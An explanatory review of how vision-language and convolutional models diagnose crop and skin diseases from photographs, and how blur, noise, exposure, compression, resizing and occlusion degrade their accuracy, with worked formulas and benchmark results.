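# Reliability of vision-language diagnostic models on poor-quality and unfamiliar field images

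## How a photograph becomes a diagnosis

Vision-language models (VLMs) take an image and text as input, and either relate the two or answer in words. They can be used to diagnose diseases from ordinary photographs. A farmer photographs a spotted leaf, or a patient photographs a rash, and the model returns the name of a disease. Convolutional networks (CNNs), an older type of image classifier, do the same job without language by choosing from a fixed list of labels. Both types learn from large collections of pictures and can fail when a new photograph looks unlike those pictures.

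*Identifying plant diseases using artificial intelligence* (2026), from the French agricultural research organisation CIRAD, describes an image-recognition service run by the Pl@ntNet consortium and now in public testing. Farmers, technicians and researchers upload a phone photo of a sick plant and get an initial diagnosis. General-purpose chatbots also accept plant and medical photos, but OpenAI tells developers not to use its models for medical advice, and Anthropic's *Vision*, a guide to image input for its Claude models, warns that the models' outputs do not replace a professional diagnosis.

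### From the camera to the visual encoder

When a phone photographs a tomato leaf with bacterial spot, a disease that produces small dark lesions, its sensor records only one colour (red, green or blue) at each pixel. Software estimates the other two, as *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) explains, and most modern phones also merge several frames into one picture. The phone then removes noise, corrects the colours for the light in the scene, adjusts the tones and compresses the result, steps that *Task-Aware Image Signal Processor for Advanced Visual Perception* (2025) lists in order. All this processing is meant to make the picture look good to people. According to *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017), manufacturers choose some of the colour settings for aesthetic effect, so two phones may well show the same lesion in different browns. JPEG, the usual file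 format, reduces file size mainly by discarding some of the fine detail.

The phone may also store the date and place in the image file. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's models read that information, so the model doesn't have the season or region unless the farmer types them in. A plant pathologist would probably ask about these first.

The next step is resizing. According to Anthropic, Claude models before version 4.7 receive a 2,000 by 1,500 pixel leaf photo at 1,269 by 952 pixels, while later ones receive it at full size. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra keeps the original size by default but uses a smaller version if the developer selects the "high" detail setting. Researchers often shrink images much further to save computing time. *AgriPath* (Mooraj, Pantazopoulos and Suglia, 2026), a comparison of model types on crop diseases, capped the longest edge at 512 pixels for the models that answer in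 text. That cap reduces the leaf photo to 512 by 384 pixels, and a lesion 20 pixels wide to about 5. A test result therefore applies to a model at a particular image size, which may differ considerably between studies of the same model.

The model now cuts the picture into square patches. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, introduced this design, the Vision Transformer, and many current VLMs build on it. An image of height *H* and width *W*, cut into patches with sides of *P* pixels, gives

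$$N = \frac{HW}{P^2}$$

patches. With 14-pixel patches, an image of 896 by 896 pixels gives 4,096 of them. Each patch holds 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers, one for every colour at every pixel. The model multiplies these by a matrix it learned in training, which yields a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length), and adds a second vector that encodes where the patch sat in the image. Then a series of layers updates each patch's vector with information from all the other patches. A dark patch inside a yellow halo on a leaf thus ends up with a different vector from an equally dark patch of soil. The part of the model that does this work, turning pixels into the numbers that the rest of the model uses, is the visual encoder.

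Models that write text usually condense the encoder's output before passing it to the language part. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, uses averaging to reduce 4,096 patches to 256 "visual tokens", according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). In Alibaba's Qwen series, the number of tokens has varied with image size since Qwen2-VL, whereas the first Qwen-VL resized every image to 448 by 448 pixels, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026). Qwen2.5-VL merges each block of two by two patches into one token, so an image produces *HW*/(14 × 14 × 4) tokens, according to *VTCBench* (2025). The leaf photo would produce about 3,800 tokens at full size and about 250 at 512 by 384. At the smaller size, each token covers a square of roughly 109 by 109 pixels in the original.

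### How each type of model reaches an answer

A CNN passes small filters over the image. Early filters detect local patterns such as edges and speckles, and later layers combine these into larger shapes. The last layer gives one score to each label on a fixed list, and the softmax formula turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Mooraj and colleagues used a list of 65 crop-disease pairs, including healthy leaves. Because the shares must add up to 1 across this list, the model would assign a crop and a condition even to a photo of a shoe.

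A contrastive VLM has two encoders, one for images and one for text. The best-known example is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. In each training step CLIP processed a batch of 32,768 images with their captions. Training pushed the vector of each image towards the vector of its own caption and away from all the other captions in the batch. To diagnose the leaf, the user writes a short text for each candidate disease, and the model picks the one whose vector *t* points most nearly in the same direction as the image's vector *v*. The measure of this is the cosine similarity:

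$$\cos(v,t) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v\rVert \, \lVert t\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the vectors' lengths leaves only their directions to compare. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are perpendicular. *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) applies the same rule to medical images.

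To get percentages, the model divides the similarities by a small number, the temperature *τ*, and applies the softmax:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{S_c/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{S_k/\tau}}$$

where *S<sub>c</sub>* is the similarity for label *c*. An invented example shows how strongly this step stretches small differences. Say that "bacterial spot" scores 0.31, "early blight" 0.28 and "healthy" 0.22. With *τ* at 0.01, the lowest value that CLIP's training allowed, those become about 95%, 5% and almost nothing. Whether a diagnosis at 95% really is right 95 times in 100 is a separate matter, known as calibration.

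The wording of the labels affects the result. Radford and colleagues found that single-word captions were rare in their training data, so they put each label in a phrase such as "A photo of a …". For crops, the added words also remove ambiguity, since "rust" alone could mean corroded iron. Mooraj and colleagues wrote three phrases for each crop-disease pair, naming both the leaf and the disease, and averaged the phrases' vectors.

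A generative VLM writes its answer as text. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design, in which a visual encoder processes the image, a small "merger" network converts the encoder's output into visual tokens, and a large language model uses those tokens and the user's question to write a reply. The language model produces the reply piece by piece, and each piece depends on the image, the question and the words already written. The VLM can explain its answer and respond to follow-up questions. But its answers aren't limited to a fixed list, so researchers have to match each one to a label before they can score it. "Leaf spot", for example, could match several diseases on the AgriPath list. Mooraj and colleagues counted a reply as wrong if they could not match it to exactly one label.

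They also asked the question in three ways: as a plain request, with all 65 pairs listed, and as a multiple choice with four options. Random guessing would be right one time in four on the multiple choice but only about one time in 65 when any pair could be the answer, so scores from the two formats are not directly comparable.

These types overlap. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) notes that many models mix several training methods. The visual encoders in Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL come from the SigLIP family, which Mooraj and colleagues also tested on its own as a contrastive VLM. A chatbot may therefore share the visual weaknesses of the contrastive model inside it.

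VLMs can work "zero-shot", meaning without any training examples from the task. Radford and colleagues use the term more loosely, for datasets that the model did not train on, so a "zero-shot" model trained on web images has quite possibly already been trained on pictures of tomato blight. The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on examples from the task. In the simplest form, the developer replaces the model's last layer with a new one that has an output for each disease, and trains only that layer. Mooraj and colleagues did this for CLIP, training about 50,000 adjustable numbers and leaving the other 427 million unchanged. For the larger Qwen2.5-VL, they trained 413 million out of 8.7 billion. Fine-tuning teaches a model the distinctions that matter for the task, but it can also teach accidental features of the training photos, such as a plain grey background.

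### Three ways an image can differ from the training data

**Degraded images** have lost visual information. Wind can blur the lesions in a photo of a tomato leaf, and grain can hide the border of a mole photographed in dim light. Imam and colleagues list similar causes in medical imaging: noise from low light, blur from patient movement, uneven exposure, and compression artefacts.

A photograph may show **a familiar disease in an unfamiliar setting**. The image still contains the information needed for a diagnosis, but the disease or its surroundings look different. A model that learned bacterial spot from laboratory images of single leaves on a uniform background may receive a field image with soil, weeds and hard shadows. Similarly, a model that learned eczema from clinic photographs of light skin may receive a phone picture of eczema on dark skin. *OODBench* (2026), a test suite for VLMs,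 treats this as "covariate shift", meaning that the label occurs in the training data but the image looks very different from the training images. When the difference is systematic, researchers also call it domain shift.

**A disease or crop absent from training** is a different problem, called "semantic shift". The AgriPath list has no cassava, so a model confined to that list cannot name cassava mosaic disease, however sharp the photo is. The same problem arises when a skin model trained on acne, eczema and psoriasis is shown mpox.

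Under the formal definitions, most blurred photos also count as covariate shift, since the correct label stays the same. For diagnosis, it helps to treat blur separately from unfamiliar settings because the remedies differ. More varied training pictures can prepare a model for soil and shadows, but training cannot recover a lesion that the camera failed to record. The model should give its usual answer when a familiar disease appears in a new setting. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) argues that it should make no prediction for a class absent from training. If blur has erased the lesions, it makes sense to ask for another photo.

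Real photographs often combine poor quality with unfamiliar content, as in a blurred picture of a cassava leaf. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training sets of VLMs trained on web data, so it is hard to establish that a disease was absent from them.

### How studies score the answers

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 leaves, of which 100 are diseased.

| | Model answers "diseased" | Model answers "healthy" | Total |
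|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased leaves | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Healthy leaves | 90 | 810 | 900 |

*Accuracy* is the share of all cases that the model labels correctly, here (80 + 810) / 1,000, or 89%. *Sensitivity* is the share of diseased cases that it detects, here 80 of 100, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of healthy cases that it correctly labels healthy, here 810 of 900, or 90%. Accuracy alone can be badly misleading, because a model that labelled every leaf healthy would reach 90%, higher than the model in the table, while missing every diseased leaf.

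*Macro-F1* guards against this. For each class, the F1 score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP* counts the correct detections of that class, *FP* the false alarms and *FN* the missed cases. The diseased class scores 160/270, or 59 on a scale of 100, and the healthy class 1,620/1,730, or 94. Macro-F1 is the plain average, about 76. The model that always answers "healthy" gets 47. With 65 classes the average runs over all 65, and a rare disease counts as much as a common one.

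None of these figures gives the chance that a particular warning is correct. In the table, 80 of the 170 leaves flagged as diseased, a little under half, actually are. If only 10 leaves in 1,000 were diseased, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 8 correct warnings and 99 false ones.

Studies report accuracy losses in percentage points or in relative terms, and the two are easy to confuse. A fall from 90% to 72% is a drop of 18 percentage points, or 20% in relative terms (18 divided by 90). A fall from 20% to 2% is also 18 points, but it is a relative drop of 90% and leaves the model nearly useless.

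The source of the test images matters as much as the choice of score. Researchers commonly shuffle one collection of photographs and set part of it aside for testing; Mooraj and colleagues used 80% for training, 10% for tuning and 10% for testing. If all the diseased leaves in a collection were photographed on a grey table and all the healthy ones on a white table, a model could learn to recognize the tables, ignore the lesions and still pass, because the test photos would show the same two tables. Such a test estimates how well the model will do on more pictures from the same source, but it cannot reveal domain shift, because shuffling removes any systematic difference between the training and test sets.

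Duplicate images make the problem worse because a model can score well by remembering test images it saw in training. Mooraj and colleagues found duplicates across their own training and test sets, affecting less than 6.5% of images, and corrected this. They also labeled every image as laboratory or field according to its source dataset, which let them train a model on one kind and test it on the other. The same problem can occur to a lesser degree if the field photos for training and testing come from the same farms.

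## Blur, poor light, noise and compression

Ordinary test sets contain few bad photographs because the people who compile them usually throw those out. To measure how blur or darkness affects a model, researchers degrade good test images with software, which lets them control the severity and keep the correct label for each image. Most measurements of single faults come from these synthetic tests, whose images resemble real bad photographs only as far as the software reproduces what goes wrong in a field or a dim clinic.

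### What each fault removes

Blur mixes each pixel with its neighbours. The middle of a large brown patch stays brown because the pixels around it are brown too, but small marks fade into the leaf. If the blur averages over squares of 80 by 80 pixels, a dark spot of 40 by 40 pixels fills at most a quarter of any square and keeps at most a quarter of its contrast with the leaf. A patch 400 pixels across keeps its full contrast in the middle and loses only its sharp edge. Blur therefore removes speckles, fine mould and the concentric rings of early blight long before it removes the general browning that many diseases share. Imam and colleagues damaged medical images in seven ways, separated the coarse patterns in each image from the fine ones, and found that the damaged images had lost fine detail.

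Bad exposure can erase the difference in brightness between a symptom and healthy tissue. Image files normally store the brightness of each colour at each pixel as a number from 0 to 255. If healthy tissue has the value 180 and a white film of powdery mildew has 220, brightening the picture by 50% would take them to 270 and 330. Both would be capped at 255, making the mildew indistinguishable from the tissue. Darkening does less damage, at least in software. At a tenth of the brightness, the values become 18 and 22, which still differ. They become identical only when the picture is so dark that both round to the same number.

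Poor light also shifts colour. Orange lamplight makes a photo redder and less blue, and the phone's automatic colour correction may do too little or too much. A healthy leaf can then look yellow, which is a symptom of many virus diseases and nutrient deficiencies.

Noise is random variation from one pixel to the next. It rarely hides a large lesion, but it adds specks that can be about as big and dark as small lesions. A model that has learned to associate speckling with disease may therefore diagnose disease on a healthy leaf. The phone's noise removal causes the model to miss disease when it smooths away real speckles along with the false ones.

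JPEG compression divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a sum of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less exactly or drops them. Light compression is hard to see. Strong compression makes many blocks almost uniform, and the borders between them form a grid of straight edges that is not on the leaf itself.

### How resizing shrinks a lesion

Resizing discards fine texture much as blur does, and it affects sharp photographs too. Many CNNs and contrastive VLMs take images of 224 by 224 pixels. In a photo of 3,000 by 3,000 pixels, a lesion 80 pixels wide shrinks to

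$$80 \times \frac{224}{3000} \approx 6 \text{ pixels}$$

which is less than half the width of a 14-pixel patch. The lesion covered about 6,400 pixels in the original and now covers about 36. Even if it falls entirely within one patch, it shares that patch with some 160 pixels of ordinary leaf, and the encoder turns all of them into a single vector. At the 512-pixel limit in the AgriPath comparison, the lesion would be just under 14 pixels wide.

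Cropping a photo before it is resized preserves detail that resizing would otherwise discard. If the farmer cuts out a 1,000-pixel square around the lesion first, the lesion ends up 80 × 224 / 1,000, or about 18 pixels wide. That is wider than a patch, and the lesion covers nine times the area it would without the crop. But the crop removes the rest of the plant, including any clue from which leaves are affected. Someone also has to know where the lesion is, since a crop in the wrong place shows only healthy tissue.

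A small CNN for vegetable diseases in Bangladesh seems to have made errors of this kind. Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026, *AgroVisNet*) trained it on 224-pixel images of radish, potato and pointed gourd, and it misclassified only 9 of 1,870 images in their main test. In seven of those nine, it reported flea beetle damage on leaves that had none, and five of those leaves were healthy. Flea beetles leave punctures one to two millimetres across, and at 224 pixels a healthy leaf with a nick or a small dead fleck looks nearly the same. Mandal and colleagues mapped the image regions that drove five of the errors and found them on the leaf, not the background. They attribute the errors to the resolution and recommend more detailed images of the affected area.

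### How damage changes the model's answer

Heavy damage makes different photographs more alike. In the extreme case this is certain: two photographs darkened to pure black are the same image, whatever they showed before, so the encoder gives them the same vector. For lesser damage, a simplified picture is that every image vector *v* moves part of the way towards a common point *m*, the vector of an image with no detail left:

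$$v' = (1-a)\,v + a\,m$$

Here *a* is 0 for an undamaged image and 1 for a completely ruined one. Subtracting one damaged vector from another cancels *m*:

$$v'_1 - v'_2 = (1-a)(v_1 - v_2)$$

When *a* is two thirds, the difference between a leaf with bacterial spot and a healthy leaf shrinks to a third of its original size. Real encoders will not follow such a simple rule, but it helps explain two kinds of error.

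When the images differ less, the gaps between the labels' similarity scores also shrink. In the earlier invented example, a contrastive VLM gave bacterial spot about 95%. If damage reduces the gaps between the three similarities to a third, bacterial spot falls to roughly 70%, with 26% for early blight and 4% for healthy. Another small disturbance could then put early blight first.

The other error comes from *m* itself, which also lies closer to one label than to the others. As *a* approaches 1, the model gives every photograph that label, regardless of the plant's condition. If that label is "healthy", the model classifies a badly blurred picture of a dying leaf as healthy, possibly with high confidence.

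The direct evidence for this account is weaker than the reasoning behind it. Imam and colleagues plotted the vectors that a CNN produced for clean and damaged medical images, and found that damage moved the vectors to a noticeably different place. But the plot does not measure how much closer together the vectors for damaged images lie, which is what matters for telling one disease from another.

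### Tests of VLMs on general questions

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) applied 42 kinds of image damage at three strengths each, plus seven simple changes such as turning the picture upside down, for a total of 133 settings. Its main comparison covers nine open generative VLMs from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. The models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from MMBench, which depends heavily on the images, and 532 from MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic and professional subjects and gives ten options per question. Neither set specifically tests diagnosis.

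Most kinds of image damage had little effect on MMBench scores. At the mildest strength, 64% to 90% of the 42 kinds, depending on the model, lowered the score by no more than one percentage point. But every model lost at least 26 points under at least one setting, and the largest loss was 33.9 points, for Molmo2-8B. The most harmful settings were strong upsampling, a resizing step that fills in pixels by interpolation, and strong elastic distortion, which warps the picture as if it were printed on rubber.

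How bad a picture looked was a poor guide to how much accuracy the models lost. Severe darkening lowered the nine models' accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on average, or about 14 of the 869 questions. Mild glass blur swaps pixels with near neighbours, so the scene seems to lie behind frosted glass. A person would be much less likely to complain about it than about the darkening, but it lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, or about 70 questions.

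The models also had different weaknesses. Strong shot noise, the grain typical of dim light, lowered Gemma's accuracy by 12.9 points but that of the Qwen models by about 5. Strong pixelation lowered accuracy by about 13 points for the InternVL models and about 6 for Qwen. Size alone did not determine how well a model held up. The smallest and largest Qwen models each lost more than a tenth of their accuracy in 5 of the 133 settings, while InternVL3.5-4B, which is as small as the smallest Qwen, did so in 13. A clinic or advisory service that changes its model may therefore face new weaknesses even if the overall score improves.

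#### Measuring the loss against what the image contributed

A VLM can answer some questions without the picture, from the wording and general knowledge. Saxena and colleagues therefore also ran each test with the images removed. They define visual gain as the accuracy that the image adds:

$$\text{visual gain} = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{no image}}$$

Relative corruption error is the share of this gain that the damage destroys:

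$$\text{relative corruption error} = \frac{A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{damaged}}}{\text{visual gain}} \times 100\%$$

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 90.2% on MMBench with clean images and 42.0% with no images, a visual gain of 48.2 points. In its worst setting, accuracy fell by 30.2 points, which is one third of its clean accuracy and 63% of the visual gain (30.2 / 48.2).

On MMMU-Pro the same model gained only 11.4 points from the images, and its worst loss was 9.0 points, or 79% of that gain. A loss above 100% means that the model would have done better with no image. Qwen3-VL-4B lost more than 100% of its gain in two settings on MMMU-Pro, but its worst loss was 7.4 points against a gain of 7.1, a difference of only one or two questions out of 532. Averaged over all 133 settings, it scored about half a point higher with damaged images than with clean ones. Saxena and colleagues take this as a sign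 that it hardly used the images for these questions.

A test of diagnosis would need the same no-image baseline. A chatbot told that the plant is a tomato can name a common tomato disease without a photograph, and blur cannot make that guess worse.

#### Why visible damage is a poor guide

Saxena and colleagues suggest that glass blur and warping impair the model by rearranging the pixels inside each patch, so that the encoder receives local patterns unlike those it learned from. Darkening lowers all the pixel values together and leaves edges and shapes in place. If a lesion has the value 60 and the leaf around it 120, a picture at a quarter of the brightness has 15 and 30, and the lesion is still half as bright as the leaf. People find the dark picture hard to read because their eyes and screens handle dim tones badly, but a model works directly on the pixel values and need not have this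 problem.

They offer displaced pixels as a hypothesis, and one of their own results fits it badly. On both sets of questions, glass blur did the most harm at its mildest strength and the least at its strongest. If displaced pixels were the whole cause, moving them further should do more harm. The severity scale may also explain part of the mismatch. Researchers have to decide what counts as "low" for glass blur and "high" for darkness without a common unit, so comparisons between the two partly reflect those decisions.

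The results for the seven simple changes need similar caution. Turning the picture upside down lowered scores by 10.3 points, and inverting its colours lowered them by 10.1. But such changes may alter the correct answer to questions about position or colour, while the answer key stays the same.

These results probably understate the loss of accuracy in diagnosis. Many everyday questions concern whole objects, which stay recognizable in a blurry or dark picture, whereas a diagnosis may depend on a mark a few pixels wide or on a slight yellowing. Removing all colour lowered the nine models' MMBench scores by only 3.2 points, but a dermatologist or plant pathologist would probably lose more accuracy without colour.

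### Tests on medical images

Imam and colleagues built the MediMeta-C benchmark by damaging five sets of medical images in seven ways, each at five strengths. They added two types of noise, motion blur, zoom blur and pixelation, and changed brightness and contrast. The sets contain microscope pictures of blood cells, breast images, chest X-rays, photographs of the retina and cross-sectional retinal scans. Imam and colleagues also used MedMNIST-C, an existing benchmark of smaller images. They tested CLIP, three contrastive VLMs adapted to medicine and a model of their own, and concluded that existing models degrade severely.

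Their main measure does not show how far a model falls. For a model *f*, a kind of damage *c* and a strength *s*, the error *E* is 1 minus the accuracy. The corruption error is

$$CE_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\text{CLIP}}}$$

and the mean corruption error averages this over the seven kinds of damage. Imam and colleagues print it as a percentage. The denominator is CLIP's error on the same damaged images, so the model's own clean score never enters the formula. CLIP scores 100 by definition, even if damage ruins its answers or leaves them untouched.

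The plain accuracies, which Imam and colleagues give in their appendix, lead to a different reading:

| Model and images | Clean accuracy (%) | Average accuracy when damaged (%) | Change (points) | Mean corruption error (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, blood cells | 17.81 | 18.42 | +0.6 | 100.0 |
| BioMedCLIP, blood cells | 8.60 | 8.28 | −0.3 | 112.4 |
| MedCLIP, chest X-rays (MedMNIST-C) | 80.13 | 53.44 | −26.7 | 89.7 |
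| RobustMedCLIP, blood cells | 80.05 | 42.73 | −37.3 | 70.1 |

The blood-cell task has eight classes, so random guessing would be right about 12.5% of the time. CLIP was only slightly better than that on clean images, so it had almost no accuracy to lose. BioMedCLIP was worse than chance even on clean images, and its mean corruption error of 112.4 means only that it made more errors than CLIP. The two models that could do their task on clean images lost 27 and 37 points on corrupted ones, yet both had a lower (better) mean corruption error than CLIP. One of them is RobustMedCLIP, which Imam and colleagues fine-tuned on a small share of the clean images.

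Some models appear to have ignored the images. UniMedCLIP scored 39.57% on the clean breast images and the same under each of the seven kinds of damage, most likely because it gave all 326 images the same label. On the retinal photographs, which also have two possible labels, BioMedCLIP scored 20.94% when they were clean and under five of the seven kinds of damage. UniMedCLIP's best score on those photographs was 79.06%. The two scores add up to 100%, as they would if one model labelled every eye healthy and the other labelled every eye diseased. Damage cannot lower the score of a model that always gives the same answer, so a stable score from such a model does not show that it can handle poor images.

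The claim of severe degradation therefore holds only for the few cases in which a model could read the clean images. In the other cases, the benchmark shows that the models were not ready for the task even with clean images. The type of damage also mattered. RobustMedCLIP's accuracy on blood cells fell from 80% to 19% under impulse noise, which scatters extreme pixel values across the image, and to 24% under pixelation, but only to 68% when the brightness changed. Fine structure seems to matter more than brightness in that task. These results do not cover photographs that patients take themselves, which have naturally occurring faults in other combinations.

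### Tests on crop photographs

Mandal and colleagues damaged the test images of their vegetable-disease CNN in five ways, each at five strengths. The model scored 99.57% on the undamaged images. With 12 classes of nearly equal size, guessing would score about 8%.

| Damage | Average accuracy over five strengths (%) | Accuracy at the strongest (%) | Average loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 91.85 | 67.81 | 7.72 |
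| Blur | 90.40 | 64.06 | 9.18 |
| Darkening | 65.88 | 23.21 | 33.69 |
| Noise | 63.37 | 20.16 | 36.20 |
| Brightening | 56.40 | 23.85 | 43.18 |

The averages hide how suddenly the model fails. Its accuracy averaged 97% over the four milder strengths of blur, then dropped to 64% at the strongest. Under noise, it fell from 97.11% at the second strength to 67.33% at the third, so a developer who tested only mild noise would conclude that the model was safe. The decline was easier to detect with brightening, which lowered accuracy by 9 points at the first step.

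Darkening caused a much larger loss here than in the general VLMs, which lost 1.6 points under severe darkening. The two tests differ in nearly everything, including the strength of the damage, so the figures are not directly comparable. Mandal and colleagues attribute their result to the training photographs. They harvested the plants and photographed them under controlled light against a uniform background, then removed blurred shots and evened out the brightness between sessions. They call these field images, but by the usual distinction they are closer to laboratory images. The training photographs included almost no strong noise or large changes in exposure, but all were JPEG files, so the model was trained extensively on compressed images. General VLMs are trained on huge numbers of web pictures taken in all kinds of light, which may be why darkening affects them less.

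Clipping may explain why brightening did more harm than darkening. Pale symptoms such as mildew become indistinguishable from the leaf once both reach the maximum pixel value, whereas moderate darkening keeps them distinct. Mandal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Saad Saoud, Doukhi and colleagues (2026), in *AgriSense*, compared three image classifiers under the same blur. Their paper is mainly about a robot in a simulated greenhouse, but this separate test used PlantVillage, a large public collection of laboratory leaf images. They fine-tuned each classifier to recognize 38 combinations of crop and condition and tested it on 9,828 images.

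| Classifier | Type | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under blur (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | CNN | 98.6 | 36.91 |
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 98.9 | 59.14 |
| ViT-B/16 | Vision Transformer | 99.3 | 85.54 |

On clean images the three models are within one percentage point of each other, so a developer could reasonably choose the smallest, EfficientNet-B0, to save computing power on a phone. Under blur they are nearly 49 points apart. The 36.91% figure is the worst of the three and should not be treated as typical of crop models. It also cannot be ranked against the 64.06% from Mandal and colleagues, because the two studies used different images and there is no evidence that they applied equally strong blur.

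The Vision Transformer did best even though it divides the image into patches, the design that Saxena and colleagues suspect causes the trouble with glass blur. Both findings can be right, because glass blur scrambles shapes that ordinary blur leaves in place. The Vision Transformer is also by far the largest of the three models, so its better result could be due to its size, its design or both. The result is mildly encouraging for VLMs, since many of them use visual encoders of this type. But neither crop study tested a disease-naming VLM on damaged photographs, so the losses for chatbots used on crops can only be inferred.

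The greenhouse system is another example of stable results that do not show a model can handle poor images. Its model receives an image, a written request and sensor readings, and its outputs include a recommendation on whether to spray pesticide. Saad Saoud and colleagues altered the inputs in twelve ways, including changes in brightness, blur and noise, and every recommendation still matched its label. They then found that a simple rule that checks the written request for "anthracnose", "powdery mildew" or "botrytis" could reproduce all 283 labels in the dataset. As they point out, this does not prove that the model relied on those words. But the model could have passed the test without using the image, so the result is no evidence that it can recognize disease in a blurred image.

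### When several faults occur together

The tests above apply one fault at a time, but real faults tend to occur together. When a farmer photographs a leaf at dusk, the phone keeps its shutter open longer to gather light, and the leaf blurs because it moves during the exposure. The sensor still receives little light, which makes the picture noisy. The phone smooths the noise, sharpens the edges and compresses the file. A messaging app may then shrink the picture and compress it again before the diagnostic model resizes it.

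Darkening a photo in software does not reproduce the noise of a photo taken in poor light. Light arrives in separate particles, called photons, and a pixel that collects *N* of them on average varies randomly by about √*N*. With 10,000 photons the variation is 100, or 1% of the signal. With 100 photons it is 10, or 10%. A leaf photographed in a hundredth of the light is therefore ten times as noisy relative to its brightness, and brightening the file afterwards amplifies the noise along with the leaf. A good photo darkened in software keeps its original low noise, so the small loss that Saxena and colleagues measured for severe darkening does not show that the loss would be small for photographs taken at night.

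The order of compression and resizing also matters. If the phone compresses the 3,000-pixel photo at full size, each 8-pixel block shrinks to about 0.6 of a pixel when the model resizes the photo to 224 pixels, and most of the false edges disappear. If an app shrinks the photo to 224 pixels before compressing it, the 6-pixel lesion can fit inside a single block, and strong compression may erase it.

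Shrinking the photo this far can also reduce noise, because it merges about 180 pixels into one. If the software averages them, random noise falls by a factor of about 13, the square root of 180. Noise added after the resizing stays at full strength. A severity level in a published test is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports the image size at which the damage was done.

Adding up the losses from separate tests does not reliably predict a model's accuracy on images with several faults. The CNN built by Mandal and colleagues scored 97.11% at the second level of noise and 90.21% at the first level of brightening. If the two faults acted independently, it would score about 88% with both, but the real figure could be higher or lower because faults can interact. Blur can partly cancel noise by averaging some of it away. Low light and noise reinforce each other, because the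 lesion's contrast falls while the specks remain.

Synthetic damage is also usually more even than real damage, because software typically blurs or brightens the whole picture by the same amount. In a real photo, the camera may focus on the soil behind the leaf, or sunlight may bleach one half of the leaf and leave the other in shadow. Such a picture can have good average sharpness even though the only lesion in it is unreadable. Mandal and colleagues describe their synthetic test as a proxy and say that a set of real field photographs is still needed.

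A last difficulty is that benchmarks count every setting equally, whereas users produce some faults often and others hardly ever. The accuracy that a service would reach in use is a weighted average,

$$A_{\text{use}} = \sum_k p_k A_k$$

where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of photographs with condition *k* and *A<sub>k</sub>* the model's accuracy on them. Suppose that the photographs sent to the vegetable-disease CNN resembled its test images except that one in ten had the strongest noise. Its accuracy would be 0.9 × 99.57 + 0.1 × 20.16, or about 92%. With three in ten it would be about 76%. Synthetic tests can estimate the accuracies in this formula, but the shares have to come from counting the faults in photographs that farmers and patients send in.

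## Occlusion, bad framing and answers given without evidence

A photograph can be sharp and well lit and still lack the evidence for a diagnosis. Another leaf, splashed soil, hair, a sleeve or the fingers holding the plant may cover the lesion. The photographer may also have chosen the wrong part of the plant or body. Root rot and lack of water both make a tomato plant wilt, and a picture of the leaves may not show which is the cause. A picture of an itchy forearm can leave out the burrows between the fingers that point to scabies.

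Distance has a similar effect. If a photo 3,000 pixels wide covers one metre of crop, a 3-millimetre spot is 9 pixels wide, but less than one pixel wide after the model resizes the photo to 224 pixels. If the photo covered only 10 centimetres of leaf, the spot would still be about 7 pixels wide after resizing.

Several diseases in one frame cause another kind of error. A CNN divides a fixed total score among the possible diseases, so two that are equally visible can get at most half each, which looks the same as uncertainty between them. A generative VLM can name both, but many tests accept only one answer. Locating diseased areas in crowded frames is also hard, even when the disease is known. Alshehhi, Han and Anwer (2026), in *AgroGround*, trained Qwen3-VL to draw boxes around diseased areas and other targets, and compared its boxes with a human annotator's. On 180 images with five or more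 marked areas, the F1 score (from 0 to 1) was 0.076 before this training and 0.316 after. On the less crowded images it was about 0.6.

### Covering the lesion and covering its surroundings

If a leaf covers the lesion, the rest of the plant may look healthy, and a model can easily answer "healthy" by mistake. An extreme close-up shows the spot but cuts out the leaf's outline and veins, which help identify the crop, and brown spots on different crops can look much alike. A close-up of skin can also hide where on the body a patch is. A scaly patch on the elbow suggests psoriasis, while one in the groin is more likely to be a fungal infection.

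If a photo doesn't show which crop or body part is affected, the farmer or patient can often supply that information in text, such as "tomato" or "elbow". If the lesion itself is hidden, they usually need to take another photo.

*Partially Occluded Leaf Recognition via Subgraph Matching and Energy Optimization* (2017) covered 25% or 50% of leaves from 15 species to test whether software could still identify the species. *LeafGAN* (2020) included a step that cuts a leaf out of its background, which worked on field images with complex backgrounds but failed when several leaves overlapped. *CottonLeafVision* (2026) reported that its CNN performed worse when dead spots, fungal patches or insect damage on a cotton leaf were masked. Performance should fall in that case, but a heat map of a sample leaf cannot show how often it does.

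### Tests that cover part of the image

The benchmark by Saxena and colleagues tested 42 kinds of image damage, including three masks that hid the centre of the picture, random areas or a grid. Even at full strength, each mask lowered the nine models' average accuracy on MMBench by less than the 10.3 points lost when the picture was turned upside down.

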